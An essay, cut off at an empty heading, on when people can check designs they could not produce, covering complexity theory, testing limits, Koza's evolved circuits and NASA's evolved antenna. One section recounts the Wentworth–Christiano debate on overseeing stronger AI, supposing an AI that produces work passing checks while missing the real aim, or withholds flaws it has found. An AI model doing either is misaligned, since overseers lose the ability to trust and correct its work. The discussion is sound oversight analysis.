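# When people can check designs they could not have produced

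## What it means to check a design without being able to produce it

Checking an answer often takes far less work than finding it. Suppose someone asks for two prime numbers whose product is 8051. A simple method is to divide 8051 by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7, until one divides it exactly. The first to do so is 83, the twenty-third prime, and the result is 97. A person who is given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication.

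The gap grows quickly with size. For a 400-digit number that is the product of two 200-digit primes, the same search would take more than 10^196 divisions, while multiplying the two primes takes about 40,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer does in an instant. Mathematicians have better methods than dividing by every prime, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes numbers of about this length that nobody is likely to factor with any current combination of methods and machines.

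People often generalize this to the rule that verification is easier than generation. Generation means producing a design, chess move, proof or program that meets a stated requirement. Verification, or checking, means establishing that a given one meets it. A specification is the requirement as written down or coded, which may differ from what people want. The rule matters in practice because engineers, patent examiners, chess players and mathematicians all have to decide whether to rely on work they could not have produced.

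### P, NP and the witness

The theory behind the rule comes from computational complexity, which classifies problems by the number of steps a computer needs to solve them. The class P (for "polynomial time") contains the yes/no problems that a computer can settle in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. One example is whether two numbers share a factor larger than 1, which Euclid's method settles in at most about five divisions per decimal digit of the smaller number. Trial division, the method used to find 83, scales much worse because each extra digit in the number roughly triples the work.

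The class NP contains the yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a witness, a short piece of extra information that lets a computer confirm the "yes" in polynomial time. If the question is whether 8051 has a factor between 2 and 90, the witness is 83. If the question is whether a salesman can visit every city on a list and get home within 5,000 kilometres, the witness is the route, and the checker only has to add up the distances.

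Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker who can solve the problem quickly can ignore the witness. So in this framework, checking is never substantially harder than solving. It is sometimes substantially easier if and only if P and NP are different classes. Most computer scientists believe they are different, but nobody has proved it.

Even a proof that checking is easier than solving in NP would show little about problems in general, because NP includes only problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check. Complexity theory does not establish whether a bridge design, a business plan or a medical treatment resembles those problems.

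How hard a design is to check also depends on whether the producer hands over the witness. Anyone can make a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes. If the producer passes on only the product, the checker has to search for the factors to confirm that there are exactly two, which is harder than making the number. If the producer also supplies the factors, checking is easy.

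### One case and every case

A witness proves that something exists, such as a factor or a route. Most design requirements, however, must hold in every case. A multiplying circuit must give the right product for all pairs of numbers, and a bridge must carry every load within its rating. A simple model of such a requirement in logic is the claim that a formula is true however its variables are set. With n variables that can each be true or false, the formula has 2^n cases, and showing that it is true in one case proves nothing about the others. Most theorists believe that some true claims of this kind have no short witness, though this too is unproved.

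Factoring is easier to check than most problems because a "no" answer also has a short proof. To show that 8051 has no factor between 2 and 80, it is enough to give the factorisation 83 × 97 and confirm that both numbers are prime, which a computer can do quickly. A number has only one prime factorisation, so this rules out any factor in that range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses factoring as its example of a problem that has short witnesses for both "yes" and "no" but that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

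A single counterexample, by contrast, refutes a "for all" claim. One wrong product proves that a multiplier is faulty, and anybody can confirm it by redoing the multiplication. This asymmetry between showing a fault and showing that there are none recurs throughout the subject.

Even a small circuit can have too many input patterns to test them all. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 64 inputs, each 0 or 1, which makes 2^64 possible patterns, or about 1.8 × 10^19. A tester trying a billion patterns a second would need about 585 years, and each additional input doubles the time. If the circuit has memory, its output also depends on earlier inputs, so the tester has to try sequences of patterns, and the number of tests grows much further.

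In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) calculated how long it would take to test every possible multiplication on a machine at his university. Its multiplier took two 27-bit numbers, which gives 2^54 possible multiplications. At some tens of microseconds each, testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. At a billion per second, it would now take about seven months, but ten more input bits would increase that to centuries. Dijkstra noted that the multiplier would perform almost none of these multiplications in its working life, but its users needed all of them to be right because they did not know in advance which ones they would use.

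Testing a sample of cases may miss whole classes of critical ones. Dijkstra concluded that testing a device as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs, can reveal faults but can never show that there are none. He proposed arguing from the device's structure instead. The need for such an argument grows with the size of the program. If a program has 1,000 parts and each is independently correct with probability 0.999, the chance that the whole program is correct is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

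### What a clean run of tests is worth

Coverage, the share of real-use conditions that a check examines, is tiny for most complex designs. Random testing is a partial substitute. If a design fails on an unknown fraction p of the cases it will meet, the probability that n randomly chosen cases show no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. So if the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, n random tests would all pass less than one time in twenty.

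Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons publishing series of operations with no deaths or complications, and described it as a good approximation for n above 30. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out a death rate above roughly 3% at 95% confidence, which is much weaker than showing that the operation is safe.

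If a million random tests of the circuit with 64 inputs find no errors, they put an upper bound of about three in a million on its failure rate. A failure rate that high would still allow wrong answers on about 55 trillion input patterns. For many purposes this is fine, because a user who draws patterns the same way as the tester will seldom hit one.

The rule depends on the condition "in the same way". Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, say that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs in operation, and that a program's reliability is always relative to a particular environment, so the same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another. The tester must also recognise every failure on seeing it, which is a big assumption when the right answer is itself hard to compute. The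 rule gives no protection against an attacker who chooses inputs deliberately, because the attacker needs only one of those 55 trillion patterns to make the circuit fail and does not draw at random.

Where failure would do great harm, the required amount of testing becomes impractical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Waiting for even one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy on test and about 114,000 years with ten. Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run without failure for a certain time, there is only an even chance that it will run that long again without failing.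 The observer would therefore have to watch a billion hours of failure-free operation to have even odds of a billion more.

Finding and fixing faults helps less as testing goes on, because the faults that often cause failures show up early and the rare ones remain. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold while the total time on test grew almost twelvefold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

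Littlewood and Strigini also calculate how far people could rely on the producer's record instead. If a design method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer had no prior view of it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 11/12 after ten successes. The calculation also assumes that the next job resembles the previous ones, and they know of no convincing measure of resemblance for software.

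### Passing a test, working in use, being understood

People may mean quite different things when they say they have "checked" a design. They may know that a multiplier passed a million tests, which is a fact about its past behavior. To know that it will work in use, they also need to know that the tests resembled use, that the specification captured what its users need, and that the physical device will behave in a hot cabinet next year as it did on the bench. Understanding the multiplier means being able to explain why it works and predict what it will do in new conditions.

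Long experience of use is better evidence than a test, though it also has limits. American telephone switches reportedly met a requirement to lose no more than three minutes of service a year, a record that no laboratory trial could have established. Littlewood and Strigini cite the switches as an example of complex software that was very reliable, but note that this was before the large outage of 15 January 1990.

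Understanding a design can cover cases that nobody has tried, which tests and experience cannot. An engineer who sees that a multiplier shifts and adds, much as a schoolchild does long multiplication, can argue that if every step is right then every product is right. The argument takes about a page and covers all 2^54 cases. Littlewood and Strigini list some less obvious ways that ordinary engineering relies on understanding: a well-understood theory for predicting how the design will behave, small changes from designs that people already trust, a preference for simplicity, and safety margins. A beam that holds twice the expected load will also hold the expected load. Software has no dependable equivalent of this margin, because a program can handle a heavy input and fail on a light one. If an automated search produces a design with no trusted predecessors and no theory behind its layout,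 the design may have none of these supports, and the argument for it then has to rest almost entirely on tests.

Understanding a design does not guarantee that the object built from it will work. A perfectly understood circuit can have a bad solder joint. Formal proof, in which software checks every step of an argument, has the same limit. As Littlewood and Strigini point out, a proof applies to a description of the product and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong.

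### The argument between Wentworth and Christiano

Artificial intelligence has made this question pressing. Ansh, a researcher who writes about supervising AI systems more capable than their overseers, notes that much of machine learning relies on people who know the right answers better than the model does. This stops working well when the model is more capable than they are. Scalable oversight methods are meant to help people judge AI work they could not judge unaided, for instance by having two copies of a system argue against each other. These methods rest partly on the hope that checking work is generally easier than producing it. Ansh also warns that the tasks people can evaluate are not necessarily the easier ones. Designing secure cryptography may be just as hard as making AI safe, and people may be better at judging it only because they have put more work into it.

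John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), argued against that hope in a short post. He pointed out that NP contains only problems with easily checked answers, and gave an example where checking an answer is harder than producing one: writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops. Writing such a program is trivial, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether it halts.

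Paul Christiano, a researcher who has developed schemes for delegating such work to AI systems, replied that his own confidence came from ordinary life rather than from P and NP. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort it took to commit, and a person can tell that software is useful without being able to write it. He thought the halting example showed only that borderline cases are hard. A worker asked for a pile of sand more than six inches tall can make one twelve inches tall, and nobody needs to measure it carefully. If the worker delivers a pile of 6.0000001 inches, the customer can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts and receives an obscure one can ask for another that plainly halts.

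This is a good reply to the example as Wentworth first put it. Programs that are easy to write, such as those with no loops, are also easy to check, and the impossibility applies to a checker who must handle any program submitted. Wentworth answered that a checker is in this position when the producer is an adversary. Such a producer searches for outputs that pass the check without meeting the real aim, including work that seems clear but is wrong, so asking again for something clearer gives little protection. He also thought that everyday life supplies a biased sample, because people outsource the tasks whose results they can judge. In his view, reviewing is easier than writing only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything, and if missing an error carried a death sentence, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. His sharpest example was that it is easier to write secure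 software than to verify that a given piece of software is secure.

Christiano pointed out that on those terms nobody would be competent to write papers either. He argued that delegation only requires a meaningful chance of discovering cheating. He accepted that checking arbitrary software for security is very hard, because an attacker can choose where to hide a single flaw while a defender has to watch everywhere. But the rule that checking is easier than producing also applies to finding flaws. Finding a flaw is hard, but confirming it once someone has pointed it out is usually easy, so AI systems could point out flaws for people to confirm. He asked for a counterexample, a program with a flaw so subtle that people struggle to confirm it even after being shown it.

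Wentworth replied that such counterexamples would mostly go unnoticed. People who cannot confirm a flaw do not list it among the flaws that were hard to confirm, so a short list is weak evidence that such flaws are rare. He suggested looking at contests for deliberately obscure programs, and at jury trials, where jurors may reach the wrong verdict even after one lawyer exposes the flaw in another's case. Christiano answered that people can measure how hard flaws are to confirm. They can look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, or ten, or a hundred, and see how quickly the numbers fall. In software, they can also settle a dispute by carrying out the attack, without following anyone's reasoning. He had looked at some winning entries in a contest for code with hidden malicious behaviour, and thought that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone explained it.

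Christiano seems to have the stronger argument about software. A working attack is a witness in the full sense, and the person who runs it does not need to be clever. The jury example is weaker than it looks, since juries may err for reasons unrelated to following an argument. But Christiano's second application of the rule changes the claim being tested from "this program has no flaws", which covers every case, to "here is a flaw", which a single case can settle. This substitution works only if someone capable of finding flaws is looking for them and willing to report them. If the searcher reports nothing, the checker has no witness and must judge whether the program is sound, the searcher missed a flaw, or the searcher is withholding one. Wentworth's worry about uncounted failures still applies in that situation.

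In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) moved the argument from hidden flaws to wants that are hard to state precisely. A fridge buyer wants the one that is best by his or her own long-term values, but cannot write that down as a formal condition. A proof that some fridge meets it would not help, because the buyer could not tell whether the proof's assumptions about those values were correct. Wentworth believes that most of the goods in his house are bad in ways he did not think to look for, and gives the example of a desk and screen that put the neck at an awkward angle and make it sore hours later. He says the properties that are easy to check are usually not all of the properties that matter.

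Commenters on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* raised two objections that narrow the claim. One was that Wentworth had argued against "verification is easy", when the rule is only that verification is easier than generation. A flawed chair counts against that rule only if building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing the flaw. The other was that choosing a fridge is not a hard problem in the complexity-theory sense, because it is not a formal problem. Both objections seem right, but neither undermines Wentworth's answer to the charge of exaggeration, which was that he does not need most properties to be hard to verify. For a dangerous AI system, a single essential property that is hard to verify would be enough to stop people from safely handing over the work.

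### How evolutionary search produces designs

A producer can exploit the difference between what people specify and what they want without anyone intending to deceive. This can happen in evolutionary search, an automated design method loosely based on natural selection.

An engineer first chooses how to represent a candidate design as data, for example a wing shape as a list of ten numbers. The engineer also writes a fitness function, which scores any candidate; for the wing, the score might be the ratio of lift to drag in a computer simulation. The program then creates a population of, say, 200 random candidates and scores them all. Most score badly. It picks parents from the population, favouring high scores, often by drawing a handful of candidates at random and taking the best. It combines two parents into a new candidate by crossover, perhaps taking the first four numbers from one and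 the last six from the other, and it may also apply mutation, a small random change to one of the numbers. When it has 200 offspring, it scores them and repeats the cycle. After a hundred generations the program has scored 20,000 candidates, and it reports the best. In genetic programming, a branch of the method, the candidates are themselves programs, or instructions for building a structure such as a circuit.

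The method needs each check to be quick, because it produces a design by checking thousands of candidates. It also needs candidates close to a solution to score better than distant ones. Factoring shows what happens when they don't. Suppose the program looks for a factor of 8051 and scores each candidate by the remainder it leaves, with smaller remainders counting as fitter. The number 50 leaves a remainder of 1 and scores almost perfectly, while 84, which is next to the factor 83, leaves 71. Breeding from the best-scoring candidates therefore doesn't reliably bring the program closer to a factor. With a wing, a slightly better shape usually has slightly less drag, so small gains can accumulate.

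The program keeps whichever candidates score well on the fitness function, including shapes that score well because of an error in the simulation. Anything the engineer wanted but left out of the fitness function, such as a design that a person could follow, has no influence on the result. The winning candidate comes with a score but no explanation, so people who want to know more have to build it, measure it in conditions that the score didn't cover, and take it apart.

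## Genetic programming designs that matched patented inventions

In the 1990s John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford University, began using genetic programming to design electrical circuits. His group specified what each circuit had to do, and the search produced the layout. Several of the results matched designs that engineers had patented decades earlier, so people could compare them with something they already understood.

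Most of this work concerned analog circuits, in which voltages vary continuously instead of switching between 0 and 1. A designer has to choose the parts, their values and how to connect them. Koza, Bennett and colleagues write in *The Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming* that no general automated method had previously turned a description of a circuit's behaviour into a finished design.

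### Growing a circuit from a wire

Koza's group bred programs that each built a circuit step by step from an "embryo" made up of a signal source, fixed resistors and one or more plain wires. One instruction turned a wire into a capacitor, which passes high frequencies more easily than low ones. Another turned it into an inductor, which does the opposite. Others copied a part, ran a new wire to ground or joined distant points of the circuit. The program set each part's value by doing a short calculation with random constants and mapping the result onto a scale spanning ten orders of magnitude.

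Suppose a program runs a new wire from the middle of the signal path to ground, turns that wire into a capacitor, and turns the part of the path leading to the output into an inductor. The result is a simple filter shaped like one rung of a ladder, and repeating the instructions adds another rung. The group restricted crossover so that the offspring of two programs always contained valid instructions for building a circuit.

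A circuit simulator then calculated how each finished circuit would behave, and the fitness function scored that behavior. *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) reports that checking designs in simulators took up most of the computing time for most of the results it reviews.

### A low-pass filter, step by step

One of the group's problems was to design a low-pass filter that would pass frequencies below 1,000 Hz and block those above 2,000 Hz. The source supplied 2 volts through a 1,000-ohm resistor to a 1,000-ohm load, so at most 1 volt could reach the load.

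The simulator calculated the output at 101 frequencies between 1 Hz and 100,000 Hz, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. At the 61 frequencies up to 1,000 Hz, the ideal output was 1 volt and the group accepted anything down to 970 millivolts. At the 35 frequencies from 2,000 Hz upwards, the ideal was zero and the group accepted up to 1 millivolt. The five frequencies in between did not count. The score was the sum of the errors in volts, with each unacceptable error multiplied by ten. An output of 990 millivolts at 500 Hz would add 0.01 to the score, while 960 millivolts would add 0.4.

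The circuit that scored best in the first random generation had a single capacitor between the signal path and ground. Such a circuit filters very weakly: if the capacitor is small enough for 970 millivolts to pass at 1,000 Hz, about 894 millivolts also pass at 2,000 Hz, where the limit is 1 millivolt. Later generations could still build on it.

The best circuit of the run met the requirement. It was a ladder of seven rungs, each with an inductor in the signal path and a capacitor to ground. Well above the cut-off frequency, each of these 14 parts cuts the output by roughly another half whenever the frequency doubles. According to Koza, the circuit also infringed a patent that George Campbell obtained in 1917. The patent covers a line of repeated sections, each with one element in the signal path and one across it, with the elements' values calculated from the frequencies to be passed. It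 had expired long before the experiment, so the infringement is Koza's reading of the patent, not a court's ruling.

Engineers have a well-established theory of such ladders. If all the inductors have value L and all the capacitors have value C, the cut-off frequency is 1/(π√(LC)). For example, inductors of 212 millihenries and capacitors of 212 nanofarads give a cut-off of about 1,500 Hz. An engineer given the evolved filter can therefore explain why it works and predict that larger capacitors would lower the cut-off, which nobody could learn from the score alone.

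### What counts as "human-competitive"

Koza wanted a standard for success that did not depend on the experimenters' own opinion. He calls an automated result human-competitive if it meets at least one of eight criteria. Some criteria test how well the design performs, while others mainly establish how people regard it.

| Criterion | What meeting it shows |
|---|---|
| A. It matches or improves on a patented invention, or would be patentable today | Mainly standing, though an old patent supplies a function to test against |
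| B. It equals or beats a result that a peer-reviewed journal accepted as new | Performance, relative to something reviewers valued |
| C. It equals or beats an entry in an archive run by an international expert panel | Performance, on the archive's own measure |
| D. It is publishable as new science, whatever produced it | Standing |
| E. It equals or beats the latest human solution to an old problem that people have kept improving on | Performance, relative to the best that people have done |
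| F. It equals or beats something that counted as an achievement when it first appeared | Performance, perhaps against an outdated standard |
| G. It solves an indisputably difficult problem | Standing of the problem; someone must still test the solution |
| H. It wins or holds its own in a regulated contest with people or their programs | Performance, in the conditions of the contest |

The criteria don't depend on whether anyone understands the design, or on how much of its eventual use the tests covered. Some are also easy to meet. A soccer-playing program qualified under the last criterion by finishing in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs at RoboCup, a robot soccer competition, in 1998. That result is much better evidence of how the method compares with human programmers than of whether the program plays well.

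Koza's list *36 Human-Competitive Results Produced by Genetic Programming*, last updated in December 2003, includes 23 results that involved patents. Eleven infringed an earlier patent, ten performed the function of a patented invention without infringing, and two were new inventions that he considered patentable. By 2010 his total count had grown to 76 results from many research groups, including 31 results that involved patents. One matched a nineteenth-century invention, 21 matched twentieth-century ones, and seven matched inventions patented since 2000. The other two were the new inventions from the earlier list.

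### Why an old patent is a good yardstick

An old patent sets the target before the experiment begins. Its inventor had no stake in genetic programming, and an examiner had already accepted the invention as new. The patent also describes a solution, so people can compare the evolved design with the patented one part by part, as well as measure how both perform.

But rediscovering patented designs is weak evidence about designs with no human precedent. Once people recognised the evolved filter as Campbell's ladder, they could rely on decades of theory and experience with such filters. If the search had produced an unfamiliar circuit with the same score, they would have had only the simulated voltages at 101 frequencies to judge it by. Koza's group also knew in advance that the problem had a solution and that inductors and capacitors were enough to build it. People may not know either of these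 things about a new problem.

Koza examines evolved designs that matched the function of six circuits patented in 2000 and 2001 and six lens systems patented between 1940 and 2000. In each set, only one evolved design infringed the patent. Some of the others used the inventor's principle in a different structure, and some did not resemble the patented design at all. He concludes that most results of this kind are new solutions, although 11 of the 21 designs in his 2003 list infringed.

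He says the rate of infringement is low because a requirement usually has many solutions, and the search isn't biased toward the one a person found. He adds that the fitness function usually omits some of what the original inventor had in mind, consciously or not. This is a good explanation, but it weakens the claim that the evolved designs "duplicate the functionality" of the patented ones, because they match only the part of the function that the group wrote into the score. If the inventor also wanted a circuit that was cheap, or that stayed accurate as it warmed up, the evolved circuit may lack those qualities.

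### Two controllers with no patent to match

The two new inventions are a harder test because there was no model answer. Both are ways of controlling a machine or process, which engineers call the plant. A controller compares what the plant is doing with what it should be doing and adjusts an input. For example, if an oven is too cool, the controller turns up the heater.

The most common type is the PID controller, which adds three terms. The proportional term depends on the present error, the integral term on the accumulated past error, and the derivative term on how fast the error is changing. In 1942 Ziegler and Nichols published a simple recipe for deciding how much weight each term gets. The engineer uses only the proportional term and raises its gain until the plant oscillates steadily. The engineer then sets the gain to 0.6 of that value, the integral time to half the oscillation period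 and the derivative time to an eighth of the period. If an oven oscillates every 40 seconds at a gain of 10, its controller gets a gain of 6, an integral time of 20 seconds and a derivative time of 5 seconds. Åström and Hägglund published improved rules in 1995.

Koza's group had already evolved controllers that matched patents from 1939 and 1942. Martin Keane, Koza and Matthew Streeter then searched for something better than the standard rules for tuning PID controllers. They found new tuning rules and three controllers of a different type, and compared them with the standard methods on simulated plants of kinds common in industry. They measured how closely the plant followed a change of target, how well it recovered from a disturbance, how much sensor noise affected it and how close it came to instability. Koza reports that the new rules outperformed both the Ziegler–Nichols and the Åström–Hägglund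 rules, and that the new controllers outperformed PID controllers tuned with either of those older sets of rules.

US patent 6,847,851, issued in 2005, covers both inventions. Koza had described them as patentable in his 2003 list, while the application was pending, so the patent office's decision tested that judgement. The office does not try controllers out on industrial plants, so its decision did not test how well they perform.

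The search needed runs of 29 days on a cluster of 1,000 Pentium II computers, or about 9 × 10^17 processor cycles by Koza's figures. Simulating one finished controller on the test plants takes a tiny fraction of that computation, so it is far easier to check whether a controller beats the standard rules in simulation than to find one that does.

The comparison showed only that the new tuning rules work better than the standard ones on the simulated plants and by the chosen measures of performance. Standard rules are meant to give a decent result quickly, and an engineer who spends time on one particular plant can often improve on them. A real plant may also have a sticking valve or a slow sensor that the simulation left out, so its operators would still need to test the controller on it.

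### What a circuit simulator misses

The low-pass filter shows how a design can pass in simulation and fail when built. The simulated inductors have no resistance, but real inductors are coils of wire, which do. At very low frequencies the capacitors carry almost no current and the inductors act as plain wire, so the output is 2 × 1,000/(2,000 + R) volts, where R is the total resistance of the seven coils in ohms. To keep the output at 970 millivolts or more, R can be at most about 62 ohms, or about 9 ohms per coil. Coils of around 200 millihenries often have tens of ohms of resistance. At 40 ohms each, the output would be about 877 millivolts, and the filter would fail at the frequencies it is supposed to pass. People who build ladder filters allow for this loss, but with an unfamiliar circuit they might not know which imperfections mattered.

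Part values cause similar trouble, because the search could choose any value across ten orders of magnitude, whereas manufacturers sell standard values, and the actual value varies by a few percent from one part to the next. In circuits with transistors, a simulator will usually calculate a voltage even when the current would destroy a real transistor. The tests in the filter problem could also miss a narrow spike in the output, because neighbouring test frequencies are about 12% apart.

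Once engineers notice one of these errors, they can guard against it by giving the simulated coils some resistance, restricting the search to parts in a catalogue, or testing the winner at ten thousand frequencies. These fixes don't cover flaws in the simulation that nobody has thought of, and a search that scores huge numbers of candidates is well suited to finding them. Measuring a physical circuit therefore adds a lot to a simulated score.

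### How far the tallies can be trusted

Koza's tables list 76 successes but not the failures, so there could have been 80 attempts or 8,000. This does not undermine any single result, because a filter that meets its requirement does so however many other runs failed. But the tally cannot be used to estimate how often the method would succeed on the next problem. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for predicting the next success from past ones also requires the number of failures.

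People also did much of the work. Koza and colleagues list seven steps required before a run, including choosing the embryo, the available parts, the score and the stopping rule. For the low-pass filter, they allowed only inductors and capacitors, the same kinds of parts Campbell used, which ruled out a very large number of circuits before the search began.

Koza replies that these choices need very little expertise. Many of the results in his table came from groups that used the notation engineers in the field already used. For lenses, this was the standard table of each surface's material, curvature and spacing, and nobody had to supply the laws of optics or designers' rules of thumb. With this notation, the search went from a single lens in the first generation to a four-lens eyepiece that infringed a 1940 patent. He also argues that engineers can read results in familiar notation, and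 so have more reason to trust them.

The reply is convincing about the laws of optics, although the simulator that scored each lens did contain them. It is less convincing about notation in general, because a format that engineers have used for decades already reflects what they have learned about which parts of a design are worth varying. In a field where nobody has yet worked out the right building blocks, the search would start without that help. Familiar notation makes a design readable, but a person can recognise every part of a circuit and still not understand why the circuit works.

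Koza's group used five computer systems between 1987 and 2002, and the last was 13,900 times faster than the first. The first system produced no human-competitive results and the last produced 12. Koza takes this as a sign that faster machines would produce more results, and more intricate ones. But the number of results did not rise steadily with speed. The third system also produced 12, while the fourth, about seven times faster, produced only two.

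### The awards in 2025 and 2026

An annual competition nicknamed the Humies, which Koza sponsors, has given prizes since 2004 for human-competitive results from any kind of evolutionary search. *Volume 18, Issue 3* (2025) of SIGEvolution, a newsletter for researchers in the field, describes the 2025 round. Five judges chose eight finalists from 15 entries using published papers and entry forms, then watched ten-minute presentations. Four of the judges, Wolfgang Banzhaf, Stephanie Forrest, Erik Goodman and Lee Spector, co-authored results in Koza's 2010 table. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it means that specialists in the method judge its successes.

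The 2025 winners tested their results in very different ways. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues won gold for a system that recombined 169 models for choosing pandemic policies, all developed in an international competition. Using real-world data, they reported that the system found more effective policies than human experts or AI had found alone. But nobody could rerun the pandemic under the new policies, so their effects remained estimates.

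Niki van Stein and colleagues won silver for a system in which a language model writes and revises optimisation algorithms. Several of the algorithms beat leading methods on benchmark problems with five variables. They were also competitive on problems with 10 and 20 variables, which had not been used to measure fitness during the search.

One of the two bronze awards went to a method for focusing the electrical stimulation from cochlear implants, which its designers evaluated on a computer model of a patient's inner ear. In the model, the method focused stimulation more tightly than an existing technique but used more power. This does not establish whether patients would hear better. The other bronze went to a system for designing drug crystals that are easier to press into tablets. The previously unknown crystals it proposed were predictions.

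For 2026 the organisers replaced the eight criteria with four, which appear in the Humies' *Human-Competitive Awards 2004*, a running record of the competition. A result must now be patentable as a new invention, appear in a peer-reviewed journal as new science, beat the latest human solution to a difficult problem, or win a regulated contest. Matching an old patent no longer counts, so Koza's eleven infringing designs would not qualify on that ground. A program that does well in a contest without winning would not qualify either.

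The Humies' *Call For Entries* for 2027 keeps these criteria and requires enough detail to make it credible that others could reproduce the result. Under its "arm's length" standard, evidence of a result's importance must come from outside the entrants' own circle. The procedure has no stage at which the judges repeat the work. The organisers tell finalists that their presentations should concentrate on why the work deserves to win, and that describing it is secondary. Reviewers, patent examiners and contest organisers therefore do most of the technical checking.

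This matters more for some claims than for others. The 2026 silver award went to a study that used the fossil record of tiny shelled organisms to reconstruct how marine life changed tens of millions of years ago. Researchers can compare such a reconstruction with other evidence, but they cannot observe the changes themselves. The gold went to *AutoNumerics-Zero*, in which Esteban Real and colleagues evolved short programs for calculating mathematical functions such as the exponential. A function of one 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible inputs, so anyone with an ordinary computer can compare such a program with a slower, trusted method on every input.

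## The antennas evolved for a NASA spacecraft

Koza's group judged its evolved filter by its score in simulation, but engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center built and measured a radio antenna they had evolved in the early 2000s. A later version flew on three satellites in 2006. The mission, Space Technology 5 (ST5), tested small spacecraft and new components. Each satellite weighed about 25 kilograms, was about half a metre across, and communicated with the ground through one antenna on its top and one on its underside.

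### What the antenna had to do

The original requirements appear in Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*. The antenna had to transmit at 8,470 MHz, receive at about 7,209 MHz, weigh less than 165 grams, and fit inside a cylinder 15.24 cm high and 15.24 cm wide.

Two other requirements limited how much of the power that a cable carries to the antenna could bounce back. Engineers measure this with the voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR), the highest voltage along the cable divided by the lowest. A ratio of 1 means that nothing bounces back. ST5's limits were 1.2 when transmitting, which means that about 0.8% of the power bounces back, and 1.5 when receiving, which means that 4% does.

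The remaining requirement was for gain, which compares the signal an antenna sends in a particular direction with that of a lossless antenna spreading its power evenly. Gain of 0 decibels means the two are equal, and every 3 decibels doubles the signal. ST5 needed at least 0 decibels in all directions between 40° and 80° from the antenna's axis, where the ground stations would be. The signal also had to be circularly polarised, meaning its electric field rotates as it travels. A wide, circularly polarised beam is hard to produce at two well-separated frequencies.

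A laboratory at New Mexico State University won the contract for the antennas and designed a quadrifilar helix, which has four wires wound in a spiral. The NASA group worked independently in parallel.

### Two ways to evolve a bent wire

The group decided in advance that the antenna would have four identical wire arms, each a quarter turn from the next, so it only had to search for the design of one arm. The group tried two search algorithms.

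The first algorithm evolved small programs made of drawing commands. One command added a straight piece of wire of a given length and thickness, and the others changed the direction of the next piece. The commands formed a tree, and the wire branched wherever the tree did. The second algorithm evolved lists of real numbers giving the coordinates of the points where the wire bent. An arm with four segments needed 12 numbers, and these arms could not branch.

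The fitness functions differed too. For the branching antennas, the group multiplied three penalties together, and a lower result was better. One penalty depended on VSWR, one on how far the gain fell short, and one on how many directions had too little gain. The program sampled the gain every 5°, in about 800 directions. It aimed for 0.5 decibels instead of the required 0 to allow for simulation errors. For the other algorithm, the group squared the amounts by which the gain fell below 3 decibels at the two frequencies, added them up, and left out VSWR.

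Both algorithms used a simulator called NEC4, which calculates the currents in the wires and the radio waves they produce. Simulating the whole satellite for every candidate would have taken too long, so the group treated the satellite's top as an infinite flat sheet of metal. It then simulated the best designs again on a sheet with the top's real shape and size.

The branching algorithm also accounted for imperfect manufacture. It simulated each candidate several times, with small random changes to the joint angles and wire thickness, and used the worst score. A shape that worked only when built perfectly would therefore score poorly.

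According to a NASA release in SpaceNews, the initial design took about 10 hours of computer time. Lohn and colleagues estimated that designing and building the first prototype took three person-months, compared with five for the helix.

### Measuring the first prototypes

The group built the best antenna from each algorithm and measured the branching one, ST5-3-10, in an anechoic chamber, whose walls absorb radio waves so that reflections don't affect the readings. The antenna had gains of 2 to 4 decibels over a wider range of angles than the helix did, and its gain varied little around the band that mattered most.

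The VSWR was slightly above the limit. Lohn and colleagues attributed this to a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that the antenna would pass once they corrected the mismatch. Their explanation is plausible, because connectors and cables also reflect power. But they described the antenna as 100% compliant while relying on a prediction for this requirement.

It is harder to say whether the evolved antenna was better than the helix. The mission had also issued a "desired" pattern with more gain far from the axis, rising to 4 decibels at 90°, and the contractor designed the helix for that pattern. The helix did not strictly meet the written requirement, but the mission's managers accepted it.

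In their entry for the human-competitive awards, Lohn, Hornby and Linden wrote that the contractor's helix antenna had failed the requirements and theirs had met them. The abstract in the same entry called the antennas comparable in performance. Hornby, Lohn and Linden later wrote in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (2011) that both evolved antennas had outperformed the helix. These statements are compatible if they refer to different measures. But the helix failed a specification and still satisfied the people who had issued it, so meeting or failing the specification is weak evidence of which antenna was better for the mission.

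### A new orbit and a new antenna

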